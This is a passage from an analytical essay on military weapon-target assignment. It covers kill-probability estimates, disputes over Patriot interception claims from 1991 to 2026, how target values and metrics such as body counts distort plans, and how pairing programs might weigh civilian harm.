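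Most real cases probably lie in between. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) handles them by separating failures that affect every shot at a target, such as losing track of it or misclassifying it, from those that affect only one shot. In a hypothetical case, the location is right 87.5 percent of the time, and each shot at a correct location has an independent 0.8 chance of success. A single shot still has a 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7 chance of a kill.

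| Shots fired | Failures independent | Location wrong 12.5% of the time | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A tester who fires one weapon at a time could not tell these three cases apart. A planner who needs a 90 percent chance of success would fire two weapons and consider that enough. In the second case, no number of weapons would provide that chance, but checking the location again might.

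Doubt about a target's label should be included in the target value, as with the doubtful launcher in the previous section, because it applies to all the shots at that target together. Lowering the kill probability instead gives the right answer for one shot but not for two. If labels are right 80 percent of the time, a kill probability of 0.7 becomes 0.56, and the formula gives 0.81 for two shots. The true chance of destroying the right object is 0.8 × 0.91, or about 0.73. With the doubt in the target value, the program will divide its weapons correctly, but it will still not account for the fact that a second shot raises the chance of destroying a wrong object from 0.14 to 0.18.

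A fault shared by every weapon of one type is harder to represent. Sending different types at the same target is a sensible precaution, but mixing types does not raise the score, because the formula treats two weapons with equal kill probabilities the same whether or not they have the same battery defect.

Official claims can depend heavily on the assumption that interceptors fail independently. In December 2010 the head of the US Missile Defense Agency told a House subcommittee that the chance of stopping a single missile from Iran was "well in the high 90s". *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a post on the specialist blog Mostly Missile Defense, inferred from the testimony that the agency planned to fire four interceptors at each missile. Four independent shots need a kill probability of only about 0.6 each to reach 97.5 percent together. Grego later pointed to two faults that interceptors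 shared. Vibration from the thrusters upset the guidance of one model, and a battery problem apparently affected all the interceptors. An earlier test of the model with the guidance fault had failed too soon to expose it, because someone had left out a small part during manufacture.

### The Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

According to the US Army, the upgraded Patriot had succeeded in every engineering test against missile targets before the war. It then faced Iraqi Scuds modified for longer range. These flew faster than the Soviet missiles the Patriot's designers had planned for, and they often broke up on the way down, surrounding the warhead with debris.

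On 15 February 1991, President Bush told workers at the factory that made the Patriot missile that it had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, by Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), reports that the official success rate fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent by April 1992. A panel of the American Physical Society had asked these physicists to examine the dispute.

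Part of the trouble was the meaning of "kill". *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the Army's categories. A "warhead kill" meant the Patriot had made the warhead explode, burn or fail to go off. A "mission kill" meant it had diverted the Scud without significant damage in the defended area. Everything else was "no kill", and there was no category for "probably" or "unknown". The Army also took the absence of reported damage as proof that a warhead had not detonated, which is reasonable in a dense city but much less so in open desert.

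Davis (1992) reported in *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony for GAO, that the main study of ground damage in Saudi Arabia relied on one engineer, who reached each site days or weeks after the impact. By then, crews had often filled the crater and removed the debris. The study covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, and one photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank. Several Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles.

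The Patriot's own signals were little better. Its fuse could detonate at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill, and the system would still record a kill. This is a problem for the shoot-look-shoot models described earlier, in which the defender fires again only at targets that survived, because a defender who trusted such a signal would stop firing at missiles that were still coming.

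GAO's audit *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) found strong evidence of a warhead kill, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, in about 9 percent of engagements. It found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close, in another 16 percent. The 9 percent counts only the kills that the Army could support with strong evidence, so the true rate may have been higher. The audit was subtitled "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed". According to Sullivan and colleagues, one reason is that crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently for fear that these would cause malfunctions.

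Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis looked for evidence in television footage and found almost no successful interceptions. Critics replied that ordinary video could not settle the matter, since a Scud travelled tens of metres between frames and a Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of it. In a separate review, GAO (1992) reported that experts from universities, industry and government considered the footage unreliable for counting hits. Sullivan and fellow physicists reviewed the debate and found most of the technical objections weak. They concluded that the footage cannot confirm a kill but can show a clear miss when the explosion is far enough from the Scud's path or far enough behind the Scud. That seems right, and it means the videos could provide much stronger evidence against the early claims than for them. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) contested the physicists'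 review at length in the same journal, in *Response to Science & Global Security Article “Technical Debate over Patriot Performance”*.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research corporation MITRE, also gave Congress evidence in the Patriot's favor. He said that the explosive in a Scud would demolish most houses, and that the lack of such devastation where warheads had landed showed that they had not gone off. But the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* reports that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were also duds. An unexploded warhead therefore did not show that a Patriot had disabled it.

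Even an agreed list of kills would not have given the kill probability used in Manne's formula, because the Army counted successes per Scud and the formula uses a probability per weapon. Crews typically fired two Patriots at each target. If two independent shots at each missile destroy 75 percent of the missiles, each shot has a kill probability of 0.5. The Patriot's deputy project manager told Davis that the number of interceptors fired was irrelevant to effectiveness, and Davis disagreed. By the House committee's count, at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired were launched at debris or false targets, and a success rate per Scud does not count those shots.

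Wilkening put the Patriot's single-shot kill probability in the 1991 Gulf War at 0.09 to 0.25, possibly lower. These figures match the 9 percent of engagements with strong evidence of a kill and the 25 percent in which the Army had high confidence of one. If he took his range from those figures, he treated a share of engagements as the probability that a single shot kills. He also treated 9 percent as an estimate of the kill rate, when it was only the share of engagements in which the Army could prove a kill.

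The argument about what to count returned in the 2003 Iraq war. The Army claimed a perfect record, according to *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003). Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information disputed this, citing the Army's own report, which documented 23 Iraqi launches and nine interceptions. At least one of the other 14 missiles needed no interception because it exploded soon after launch. The success rate therefore depends on whether the denominator is all missiles launched, those that threatened something, or those the defenders fired at.

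### Interception counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures are more impressive but no easier to turn into kill probabilities. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) reports that observers have identified only about 50 to 60 impacts from the roughly 500 missiles that Iran fired at Israel in June 2025, though accounts vary widely. Israel's military put the number of ballistic missiles at about 550, and press reports at the time said that Israel and the United States had intercepted about 90 percent of the missiles and drones. A missile that breaks up in flight or lands unnoticed in open country also leaves no identified impact, so the impact count does not confirm the interception rate, even though the two seem to agree.

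Officials also report successes without the number of attempts. According to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*, a US general said in August 2026 that Army units had "successfully engaged" 125 ballistic missiles in the 2025 war. In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, they had "neutralized" more than 1,200 missiles and drones. US Central Command's total for that campaign, pooled across several countries, was more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 drones. None of these figures comes with the number of interceptors fired, and defenders commonly fire several at each target.

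One attack in September 2026 shows how much that matters. *כמות מיירטים של שבוע שלם* (Walla, 2026), an Israeli news report, relays an account that US forces fired up to 70 Patriots at a single Iranian barrage against Jordan. *США потратили почти 80 ракет-перехватчиков для отражения одного удара Ирана* (Balakirev, 2026), published by a Russian state outlet but citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that they also fired more than ten interceptors of another type and that the barrage contained about 20 missiles. These figures imply roughly four interceptors per missile. The Iranian missiles carried warheads that split into several parts, so the number of targets depends on whether one counts them before or after the split.

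The barrage still damaged aircraft at Muwaffaq Salti air base. At Israel's Nevatim air base in October 2024, 32 missiles got through and damaged no aircraft, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute takes as evidence for the value of shelters and dispersal. "Each intercept represented lives saved," the head of Central Command said of the 2026 campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post. That must often be true, but interceptions are a proxy for protection, and at these two bases they were a poor guide to whether aircraft were damaged.

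### What the number is good for

Engineers who work with kill probabilities can fairly reply that much of this criticism is aimed at the wrong people. They designed the number to estimate only how likely a weapon is to work if it reaches its target. Other staff check the target's identity and location. If a weaponeer included doubts about intelligence in the kill probability, no firing test could check the figure, and nobody could tell whether a low value called for a better weapon or better intelligence.

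Knowing the kill probability accurately can also save weapons. Suppose a planner needs at least a 90 percent chance of destroying a target, and failures are independent. With a kill probability of 0.5 the planner must fire four weapons, and with 0.7 only two. A planner who had assumed 0.5 and learns that the true figure is 0.7 can halve the number fired. In an attack, firing fewer weapons can reduce the danger to bystanders, provided that the higher figure does not come from a larger warhead. In defence, it preserves stocks. TWZ cites CSIS estimates that the United States had about 2,300 Patriot interceptors before Epic Fury and between 759 and 827 in late July 2026.

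This defence holds as long as someone recombines the separate judgments before the strike. If an analyst enters 0.9 for a weapon that really achieves 0.5, better testing can correct the error. But testing will not help if the 0.9 is accurate and the program treats it as the chance of achieving what the commander wanted. For example, if someone has mislabelled a truck as a launcher and the weapon destroys it, the program will record a success.

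## Target value and military purpose

An estimate of a weapon's kill probability against a target can be accurate even if the target is not worth attacking. Manne's formula represents the target's worth separately, as the target value Vⱼ, which cannot be measured on a firing range.

Because the formula multiplies each target's value by a probability, the values set the rate at which a chance of destroying one target can be traded for a chance of destroying another. If a bridge is worth 10 and a depot 6, a plan with a 60 percent chance of destroying the bridge scores the same as a plan that is certain to destroy the depot. Commanders seldom state their priorities that way, so somebody else, perhaps a staff analyst or whoever set the software's defaults, may have to supply the numbers.

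### Turning priorities into numbers

The quickest way to assign values is to number the priority list from the bottom, so the first of ten targets is worth 10 and the second is worth 9. The ratio between the top two then depends on the length of the list. Suppose a force has two weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.4. If the list contains only two targets, worth 2 and 1, the best plan sends both weapons to the first. If the staff adds eight minor targets at the bottom, the top two become worth 10 and 9, and the best plan sends one weapon to each, although nothing about those two targets has changed.

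In a scoring scheme, analysts rate each target on several criteria, multiply the ratings by weights and add up the results. Suppose a radar rates 9 for importance and 2 for urgency, while a mobile launcher rates 5 and 8. The radar leads by 6.9 to 5.9 if importance counts for 70 percent, but the launcher leads by 6.5 to 5.5 if the weights are equal. The choice of scale also affects the targets' relative values. Two targets rated 4 and 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 would rate 3 and 1 on a scale of 0 to 4, which makes the first worth three times the second instead of twice. If one criterion is how easy the target is to destroy, the program counts that twice, because the kill probability already includes it.

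In air defence, software can calculate target values from tracking data, a process called threat evaluation. It uses a missile's speed and heading to estimate what the missile will probably hit. A natural value for the missile is the chance of a hit multiplied by the worth of the site. This value has a firmer basis than a rating, but someone still has to decide what the sites are worth, and the method fails when several missiles threaten the same site, as in the earlier air base example.

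Analysts can also ask experienced officers for the rates of exchange directly. An officer who considers a 60 percent chance of destroying the bridge as good as certain destruction of the depot has in effect valued the bridge at 10 and the depot at 6. This method fits the formula best, but officers disagree, and an average of their answers may match nobody's view.

These differences matter because plans depend on more than the order of the targets. The earlier example of three identical weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.5, shows this.

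| Weapons at the first target | Weapons at the second target | Surviving value if the targets are worth 10 and 6 | Surviving value if they are worth 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.75 | 10.25 |

Lowering the second target's value from 6 to 2 does not change the ranking, but it moves all three weapons to the first target, because that plan now has the lowest total, 3.25. The plan changes at 2.5, and any value between 2.5 and 10 gives the two-and-one plan, so in this example the staff only needs to know which side of 2.5 the value is on. Treating the ranking as a strict order of priority, as the Tomahawk model can do with its goals, would send all three weapons to the first target at either value.

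Maven apparently produces such rankings. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that the system, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and prioritized them by importance. The report does not explain how the system measures importance, or whether the staff who choose weapons receive anything more than the ranking.

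### Targets that depend on one another

Manne's formula adds up the values of separate targets, which is correct only if the value of destroying one target does not depend on what happens to the others.

Suppose two bridges cross the same river. Stopping the enemy from crossing is worth 10 points, so the staff gives each bridge a value of 5. A fuel depot is worth 6, and the force has two weapons that never miss. The program attacks the depot and one bridge, for a score of 11. Enemy traffic then moves to the other bridge, so the strikes achieve only the 6 points for the depot. Destroying both bridges would have scored 10, but it would have stopped the enemy from crossing and so achieved all 10 points.

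Adding target values can also overstate what an attack achieves. Suppose a pipeline has two pumping stations and stops working if either fails. Stopping the fuel is worth 10, and the staff gives each station a value of 10. The program assigns a weapon to each station and scores 20 for destroying both. The second weapon adds nothing, and it could have destroyed the depot instead.

In both cases the solver works correctly and the facts about the targets are right, so the error is in how the objective was specified. A planner can fix the first problem by listing the river crossing as a single target that survives unless both bridges fall. That works when the staff knows which targets belong together, but nobody may know this for a national air defence network or an industrial economy. A hundred targets make 4,950 pairs, and some effects depend on three or more targets. The fast pattern-based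 solvers also rely on each target having a separate score, so a formula that tied many targets together would probably make them much slower.

The US Air Corps Tactical School built a theory of bombing on this kind of dependence. According to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, the school taught that a modern war economy is a web of interdependent nodes, and that precise strikes on a few of them could make it collapse. In the formula's terms, the right few targets would be worth far more than the sum of their separate values. The article concludes that the early theorists were wrong about how the collapse would happen and how long it would take.

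The bombing of Germany shows how hard such values are to establish, even afterwards. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a study from the Washington defence research institute CSBA, describes how German fighter production rose until September 1944 while American bombing grew heavier. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who led the official postwar study of the German war economy, later called the decision to bomb German war industry perhaps the greatest miscalculation of the war. But output might have risen faster without the bombing, and Galbraith's own division estimated that bombing reduced Germany's armaments output by somewhat more than 15 percent in the second half of 1944.

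CSBA adds that factory output does not measure the resources Germany used to defend itself. By the end of 1943, almost 70 percent of German fighters were in Germany or on the Western Front, which left the armies in Russia with little air cover. By the time of the Normandy landings, air defence took about a third of German munitions output. A planner who valued each factory by its production would therefore have missed part of its value as a target, which was that Germany gave up resources elsewhere to protect it.

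### Targets that the enemy repairs

The formula also gives full credit for destroying a target that the enemy soon repairs. Suppose that keeping a missile site shut for a 30-day campaign is worth 10 points, but the enemy can reopen it after three days. One strike is then worth only 1 point. A factory worth 4 points that would take a year to rebuild is a better target, but the program ranks the missile site higher because it scores the strike at 10. If the staff puts the site back on the list each time it reopens, ten strikes will keep it shut for the month, and the formula will score them at 100 points instead of 10.

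A British Admiralty study during the Second World War avoided this mistake by comparing the dangers to British cruisers in months of lost service. It counted the months each damaged ship spent out of service, and counted a sunk ship as 36 months, about the time needed to build another. Bombs had caused more than half of the casualties, but the average torpedo casualty was about three times as serious, and torpedoes caused considerably more months of lost service overall.

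### Guns on merchant ships

Wartime analysts also had to decide whether merchant ships should carry anti-aircraft guns. German and Italian aircraft were damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the navy had put guns and crews on some of the ships. The guns were expensive, other units needed them, and the crews had little training. According to Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), an article on a naval history blog, the crews shot down the attacking aircraft in only 4 percent of attacks.

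That made the guns look like a waste, until the analysts realized they had measured the wrong thing. The guns were there to protect the ship, and gunfire could do that by spoiling the attacker's aim even if it never hit the aircraft. In attacks by level bombers, the chance of being sunk was 25 percent for ships that did not fire and 10 percent for ships that did. The figures for dive-bombing were similar, and the merchant ships kept their guns.

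If the guns caused the whole difference, they shot down 4 aircraft and saved 15 ships in 100 attacks. Their effect may have been somewhat smaller, because the comparison was not an experiment. Some of the ships that did not fire had guns, and a crew taken by surprise would be both less likely to fire and easier to hit. Still, the difference is large, and only a strong bias of this kind would reverse the conclusion.

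The analysts corrected a similar mistake about convoys, where the share of ships lost was a better measure than the number sunk per attack. Naval Gazing explains that submarines sank about the same number of ships per attack whether the convoy was large or small, which made large convoys seem to give no extra protection. But losing three ships out of 60 is better than losing three out of 20, and large convoys were hardly any easier for submarines to find.

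In both cases, the analysts could replace a poor measure with a good one because the navy recorded ship losses, which were close to what it cared about.

### The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no such record of progress toward their goal, a stable South Vietnamese government that could survive on its own. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, pressed for measures of progress anyway, and the main one became the number of enemy dead. The rationale was that, in a war of attrition, an enemy losing soldiers faster than it could replace them would eventually have to stop fighting. Official figures showed that the war had reached this "crossover point" in December 1966, but American forces fought on for about six more years.

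*Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) describes how counting enemy dead shaped behaviour in the Vietnam War. Headquarters kept box scores on chalkboards, and units with high counts earned medals, promotions and time away from the field. This gave officers reason to exaggerate their counts. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, commended one brigade for killing 128 enemy at My Lai, where the dead turned out to be civilians. Even when counts were honest, rewarding high ones encouraged heavy firepower, which killed civilians and turned the population against the government the Americans were trying to establish.

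The management scholar Steven Kerr drew a related lesson from the Vietnam War in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so they had a personal reason to help win it, whereas soldiers in Vietnam went home after a year regardless of how the war was going.

Blanken and Lepore model this contrast mathematically. Political leaders cannot observe real success, so they choose a metric. The military either pursues the leaders' real goal whatever the metric or simply maximizes the metric. In one example, the right choice is a direct attack against a weak enemy and an indirect attack against a strong one. A metric that awards one point for the right choice and none for the wrong one produces the right behaviour, but the score is always 1, so the leaders never learn how the war is going. With another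 metric, the score is 1 whenever the enemy is weak and 2 whenever it is strong, so the leaders learn exactly what they are facing, but the metric achieves this by rewarding the wrong attack each time. A measure can therefore be very informative and still do great damage once people work to raise it.

The model could also explain the optimism of 1967, when Westmoreland said that the end of the war was coming into view. Suppose a high body count would mean 8 points of real progress if the army were pursuing the leaders' goal, but only 2 if it were pursuing the count. Leaders who think the two equally likely will estimate 5. If the army is pursuing the count, they have overestimated progress by 3 points, and better counting would not correct the error.

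The two wars illustrate the model but do not test it, since they differed in many ways besides how long soldiers served. Blanken and Lepore acknowledge that the army might have failed even with the right incentives, because it did not know how to use force to build a stable government. When a reporter asked Westmoreland for the answer to insurgency, he replied, "Firepower." A better metric might have helped the army see that problem sooner, but the army would still have lacked a strategy for solving it.

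The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the US Navy, treats the body count as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law*, Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues distinguish measures of effectiveness, which record the effect that an organization wants, from measures of performance, which record activity thought to accompany it. Measures of performance are easier to collect but easier to manipulate. Analysts often have to use them because nobody can define or observe the effect itself.

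A pairing program has no career incentives and cannot exaggerate enemy deaths, so in that respect it is safer than a brigade staff. However, a brigade commander can judge that a raid would raise the body count but harm the war effort, and refuse to order it. The program can only optimize its score, so it always corresponds to the type of army in Blanken and Lepore's model that maximizes the metric. If its target values come from a measure of performance, it will maximize that measure even without bad incentives.

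### Strike counts in the Iran war

Some analysts think that American leaders made a similar mistake in 2026. *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war and had destroyed more than 13,000 by the ceasefire. Yet intelligence reports suggested that Iran had regained the use of most of its missile sites and launchers and restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Steve Feldstein, a former US State Department official, later told Newsweek that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". When *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported this in November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the strait.

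The total of 13,000 is hard to interpret because the sources count different things. In his article, Feldstein counts targets destroyed, while O'Connor counts targets struck. At a Council on Foreign Relations meeting, published as CFR's *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Feldstein spoke of 13,000 strikes. One target may take several strikes and survive them all. None of these counts measures how long a target stayed out of use.

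Officials describe the campaign differently. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it, said in March that AI helped leaders make the right decisions faster than the enemy and that a human always made the final decision on what to strike. According to the Washington Post report quoted in the Washington Examiner, Maven and Claude were also reducing Iran's ability to counterstrike. Jack Shanahan, a former director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the CFR meeting that Iran had lost the conventional fight at the outset. Feldstein acknowledges that the strikes killed most of Iran's senior leadership and severely degraded its navy, but he objects that this damage did not amount to victory. The official statements do not answer that objection.

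His claim about what leaders believed is harder to support. Officials who announce a large number of strikes may know that the number does not measure progress. In *Substitute for Victory*, a University of Copenhagen thesis, Larsen argues that politicians have used such measurements to show the media and the public that a war is succeeding. Cooper seems to have seen the limits of the target list. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, he told the Pentagon and the White House by July that the list "had been mostly exhausted." The force had used up most of its list without ending the war, which suggests that the list was a poor guide to victory.

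The public evidence does not show whether the values in a pairing program were partly to blame. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. An international relations scholar writing for Georgia Tech (2026) argues more broadly that digital systems are only as good as the organizations that use them. The defence analyst John Arquilla argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war by itself, and that AI will not change this. If he is right, no set of target values would have won this war from the air, and the fault lay in the choice of strategy. But if the United States could have kept the strait open by giving more weight to targets that Iran could not quickly restore, the values were part of the problem.

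### Whose judgement the values express

A commander could fairly object that deciding what matters in a war is a commander's job, and that the program only applies the decision. Joseph Hoecherl, a US Air Force officer, partly agrees, writing in *The Evil Genie* that people have to decide what goes into an algorithm and how to use what comes out. But he thinks military AI is most likely to go wrong in the choice of metric. Under the test he proposes, a metric needs more work if someone can imagine a good score alongside a bad real outcome.

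Hoecherl's example is an Air Force readiness measure that divides the number of people available by the number of authorized posts. A unit with 80 people for 100 posts scores 80 percent. If headquarters abolishes 20 of the posts, the unit scores 100 percent with the same 80 people. He has seen highly educated colleagues recommend a ban on new posts to help such scores recover.

The objection is right that whoever deliberately chose the number answers for the result, as with a casualty threshold. The commander must also still make the separate legal judgement about military advantage, however high the target's value. But the objection depends on the assumption that the program's numbers match what the commander decided. A commander who ranks one target above another has not decided whether the second is worth 6 or 2, and a commander who wants a river closed has not said that one bridge is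 worth half as much as two.

The staff can check whether a target value reflects the commander's judgement by describing how it affects the plan. In the three-weapon example, a value of 2 sends the third weapon to the first target. This raises the chance of destroying that target from 75 to 87.5 percent but gives up a 50 percent chance of destroying the second. If the commander rejects that exchange, the value of 2 did not reflect the commander's judgement. With hundreds of targets, nobody could review every such choice, but the staff could show the commander those where a small change in value would move a weapon to a different target.

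## Civilian harm as an omitted term, a price or a limit

The target values in Manne's formula determine how much of one target a plan may give up for another. The standard formula leaves out civilian harm. A program can trade harm against targets in the same way if someone assigns harm a value on the same scale. Alternatively, it can reject every option above a set amount of harm and ignore differences in harm among the rest. These three treatments can lead a program to choose different weapons even when every estimate is accurate.

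### One target and two weapons

Suppose a target is worth 10 and a planner has two ways to attack it. Option L, a large weapon, has a kill probability of 0.9 and would kill four civilians on average. Option S, a small weapon, has a kill probability of 0.8 and would kill 0.5 civilians on average.

With no harm term, L scores 10 × 0.9 = 9 and S scores 8, so the program picks L. A price subtracts a fixed number of points for each expected death. L scores one point more than S before the price is applied but causes 3.5 more expected deaths, so the program picks S once the price exceeds 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.29 points per death. A limit does not change the scores but removes any option whose expected deaths exceed it. Under a limit of 5 expected deaths, both options pass and the program picks L again, although L's expected harm is eight times that of S.

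| Treatment of harm | Score of L | Score of S | Choice | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | L | 4 |
| Price of 0.2 per death | 8.2 | 7.9 | L | 4 |
| Price of 1 per death | 5 | 7.5 | S | 0.5 |
| Limit of 5 deaths | 9 | 8 | L | 4 |
| Limit of 3 deaths | Barred | 8 | S | 0.5 |

A price that leads to S here may still be far too low for other decisions. At 0.3 points per death, destroying a target worth 10 points offsets 33 deaths. If the only available weapon had a kill probability of 0.9 and would kill 29 people, the strike would score 9 − 8.7 = 0.3, and the program would recommend it over doing nothing.

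The effect of a price also depends on the target values. If the staff raised this target's value from 10 to 100, the price would have to exceed 2.9 for the system to choose S. Inflating target values therefore gives civilian harm less weight, even if its price stays the same.

If civilian harm is a limit, the program can't exceed it, however valuable the target is. But harm below the limit doesn't affect the program's choice. With a limit of 5 expected civilian deaths, it would accept 4.9 instead of 0.5 for the smallest gain in kill probability.

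The difference grows when a force repeats the choice. Against 100 such targets, L would destroy 90 on average and kill 400 civilians, while S would destroy 80 and kill 50. If the force could see which 20 targets had survived and attack them with S again, it would destroy 16 more, for a total of 96 targets destroyed and 60 civilians killed. That is better than L on both counts, though it takes 20 more weapons and works only if the targets stay where they are and the second shots fail independently of the first. A program that assigns one weapon per target under a limit of 5 deaths per strike could not produce this plan.

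### Lethality against collateral risk

In *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes*, a US Air Force dissertation, Dillenburger (2012) studied the same trade-off but let the program choose the aimpoint. Each simulated scene is a square 100 metres across, with one military target and 20 to 30 "collateral objects" that the attacker wants to spare. Each aimpoint has a score for lethality and a score for collateral risk. Lethality is the chance of destroying the target. Collateral risk is the expected number of collateral objects destroyed, with each object weighted by how much planners want to avoid hitting it. If a school stands east of the target, aiming slightly to the west lowers both scores.

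The program looks for the Pareto front, the set of aimpoints whose lethality cannot be improved on without adding collateral risk. Lethality in these scenes depends only on the aimpoint's distance from the target, so the program can keep the aimpoint with the lowest collateral risk at each distance, then discard any that is worse than another on both measures. This took 37 minutes for the main test scene, compared with almost four hours for a general-purpose search method and more than a week for trying every point on a fine grid.

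Someone still has to choose a point on the front. Under "lethality first", the planner sets a minimum lethality and the program finds the aimpoint with the least collateral risk that meets it. Under "collateral first", the planner sets a maximum collateral risk, like the limit in the earlier example, and the program finds the aimpoint with the highest lethality within it. The planner can also set a price by weighting the two scores. In one scene, weighting lethality three times as heavily as collateral risk gave an aimpoint with a 69 percent chance of destroying the target and a collateral risk of 1.41. Requiring only 50 percent lethality lowered the risk to 1.04.

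Dillenburger compared these rules with aiming straight at the target in 100 random scenes. The minimum lethality was 80 percent, and the maximum collateral risk was 0.2.

| Aiming straight at the target, compared with | Lethality | Collateral risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality first | 14% higher | 41% higher |
| Collateral first | 26% higher | 176% higher |

This makes offset aiming look like a good trade, but the averages include some odd strikes. One collateral-first aimpoint was almost 27 metres from the target, although the simulated weapon did damage only within 5 metres of its impact. A commander would call off a strike that could not hit its target, but the model has no option to do so and instead aims at the nearest acceptable ground. Dillenburger also presents aiming straight at the target as current policy, yet he explains elsewhere that official procedure considers offset aiming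 in its later stages. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much the official procedure would gain.

In a separate set of 100 scenes, he tested the damage model that he says official estimates use. It treats everything inside a circle around the point of impact as destroyed and everything outside as safe, whereas real damage fades with distance. Compared with the average of three models in which damage fades, the all-or-nothing model overstated lethality by 37 percent and understated collateral risk by 51 percent. The later journal version, *Pareto-optimality for lethality and collateral risk in the airstrike multi-objective problem* (Dillenburger, Jordan and Cochran, 2019), reports errors in the same directions.

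The 51 percent depends partly on how Dillenburger made the models comparable. His measure of range adds up the chance of damage along a line outward from the impact. By that measure, a weapon that destroys everything within 10 metres has the same range as one that destroys half of what lies within 20 metres. But the second weapon covers four times the area, so it destroys twice as many objects if they are evenly scattered. If he had matched the models by area, this difference in average collateral risk would have disappeared.

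The official circle may also be wider than the one he simulated. He says its radius represents the largest distance at which a weapon is hazardous, given thresholds of acceptable damage. If it is wider, official estimates would understate the risk by less than 51 percent, or even overstate it. The finding about lethality is more reliable, at least for accurate weapons, because a model that places all the damage close to the impact will overestimate how many kills such a weapon achieves.

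The simulation has other limits. Its objects are placed at random, unlike real streets and houses, and have no occupants, so an empty shed counts as much as a full apartment block unless a planner adjusts the weights. It also assumes that the target's location is always correct. The four damage models are mathematical curves, and Dillenburger left the Air Force's weapon-effects tools for future work. His percentages are therefore good evidence that the choice of aiming rule and damage model matters, but weak evidence about the size of the error in real strikes.

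His comparison of weapons closely resembles the choice between L and S. Replacing a large weapon with a smaller, more accurate one cut collateral risk by 75 percent and lethality by only 10 percent. Two of the smaller weapons, both aimed slightly off the target, would reach about 90 percent lethality with over 70 percent less collateral risk than the large one. As with the repeated shots earlier, this assumes that the two weapons fail independently.

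The dissertation also covers supplies dropped by parachute, which can damage buildings and have occasionally killed people. In that problem, the only objective is to minimize expected damage. Dillenburger calculated that a planner who judged the best drop point to within 50 metres in each direction, and the best approach angle to within five degrees, would still cause 14 percent more expected damage than the program's solution. A more thorough search reduced the expected harm to people on the ground because the objective included that harm.

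Another chapter deals with soldiers under fire who call for an airstrike without knowing who is in a nearby building. The aircrew can shoot, leave or look again, and each choice has a penalty. In an invented case, the people in the building are hostile with probability 0.75. The penalty is 10 points for shooting civilians and 4 for leaving when the people are hostile. The expected penalty is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for shooting and 0.75 × 4 = 3 for leaving, so the program shoots. If the penalty for shooting civilians is 20, the expected penalty for shooting rises to 5 and the program leaves. In the first case, another look that showed for certain who was inside would be worth a penalty of up to 2.5 points. Manne's formula has no penalty for a mistaken strike, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

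### How common a harm term is

Dillenburger wrote in 2012 that there had been "minimal work" on airstrikes as a choice between several goals, and harm terms still seem unusual in research on weapon assignment. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) is one exception. Its algorithm starts from the effect the commander wants on each target, such as a certain kill probability, and looks for the assignment that achieves these effects with the least overkill (effect beyond what the commander asked for) and the least collateral damage. It therefore puts lethality first, for many targets at once.

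Reducing overkill and reducing collateral damage can conflict. Suppose the commander in the earlier example wants at least an 85 percent chance of destroying the target. One L gives 90 percent, and two S give 96 percent. Using L means less overkill, but it would kill four people on average, compared with one for the two S. Bogdanowicz and his coauthors report that the reduction in collateral damage "decisively" outweighed what they lost on overkill. That judgment again depends on a price, namely how much excess firepower one would accept to spare a building.

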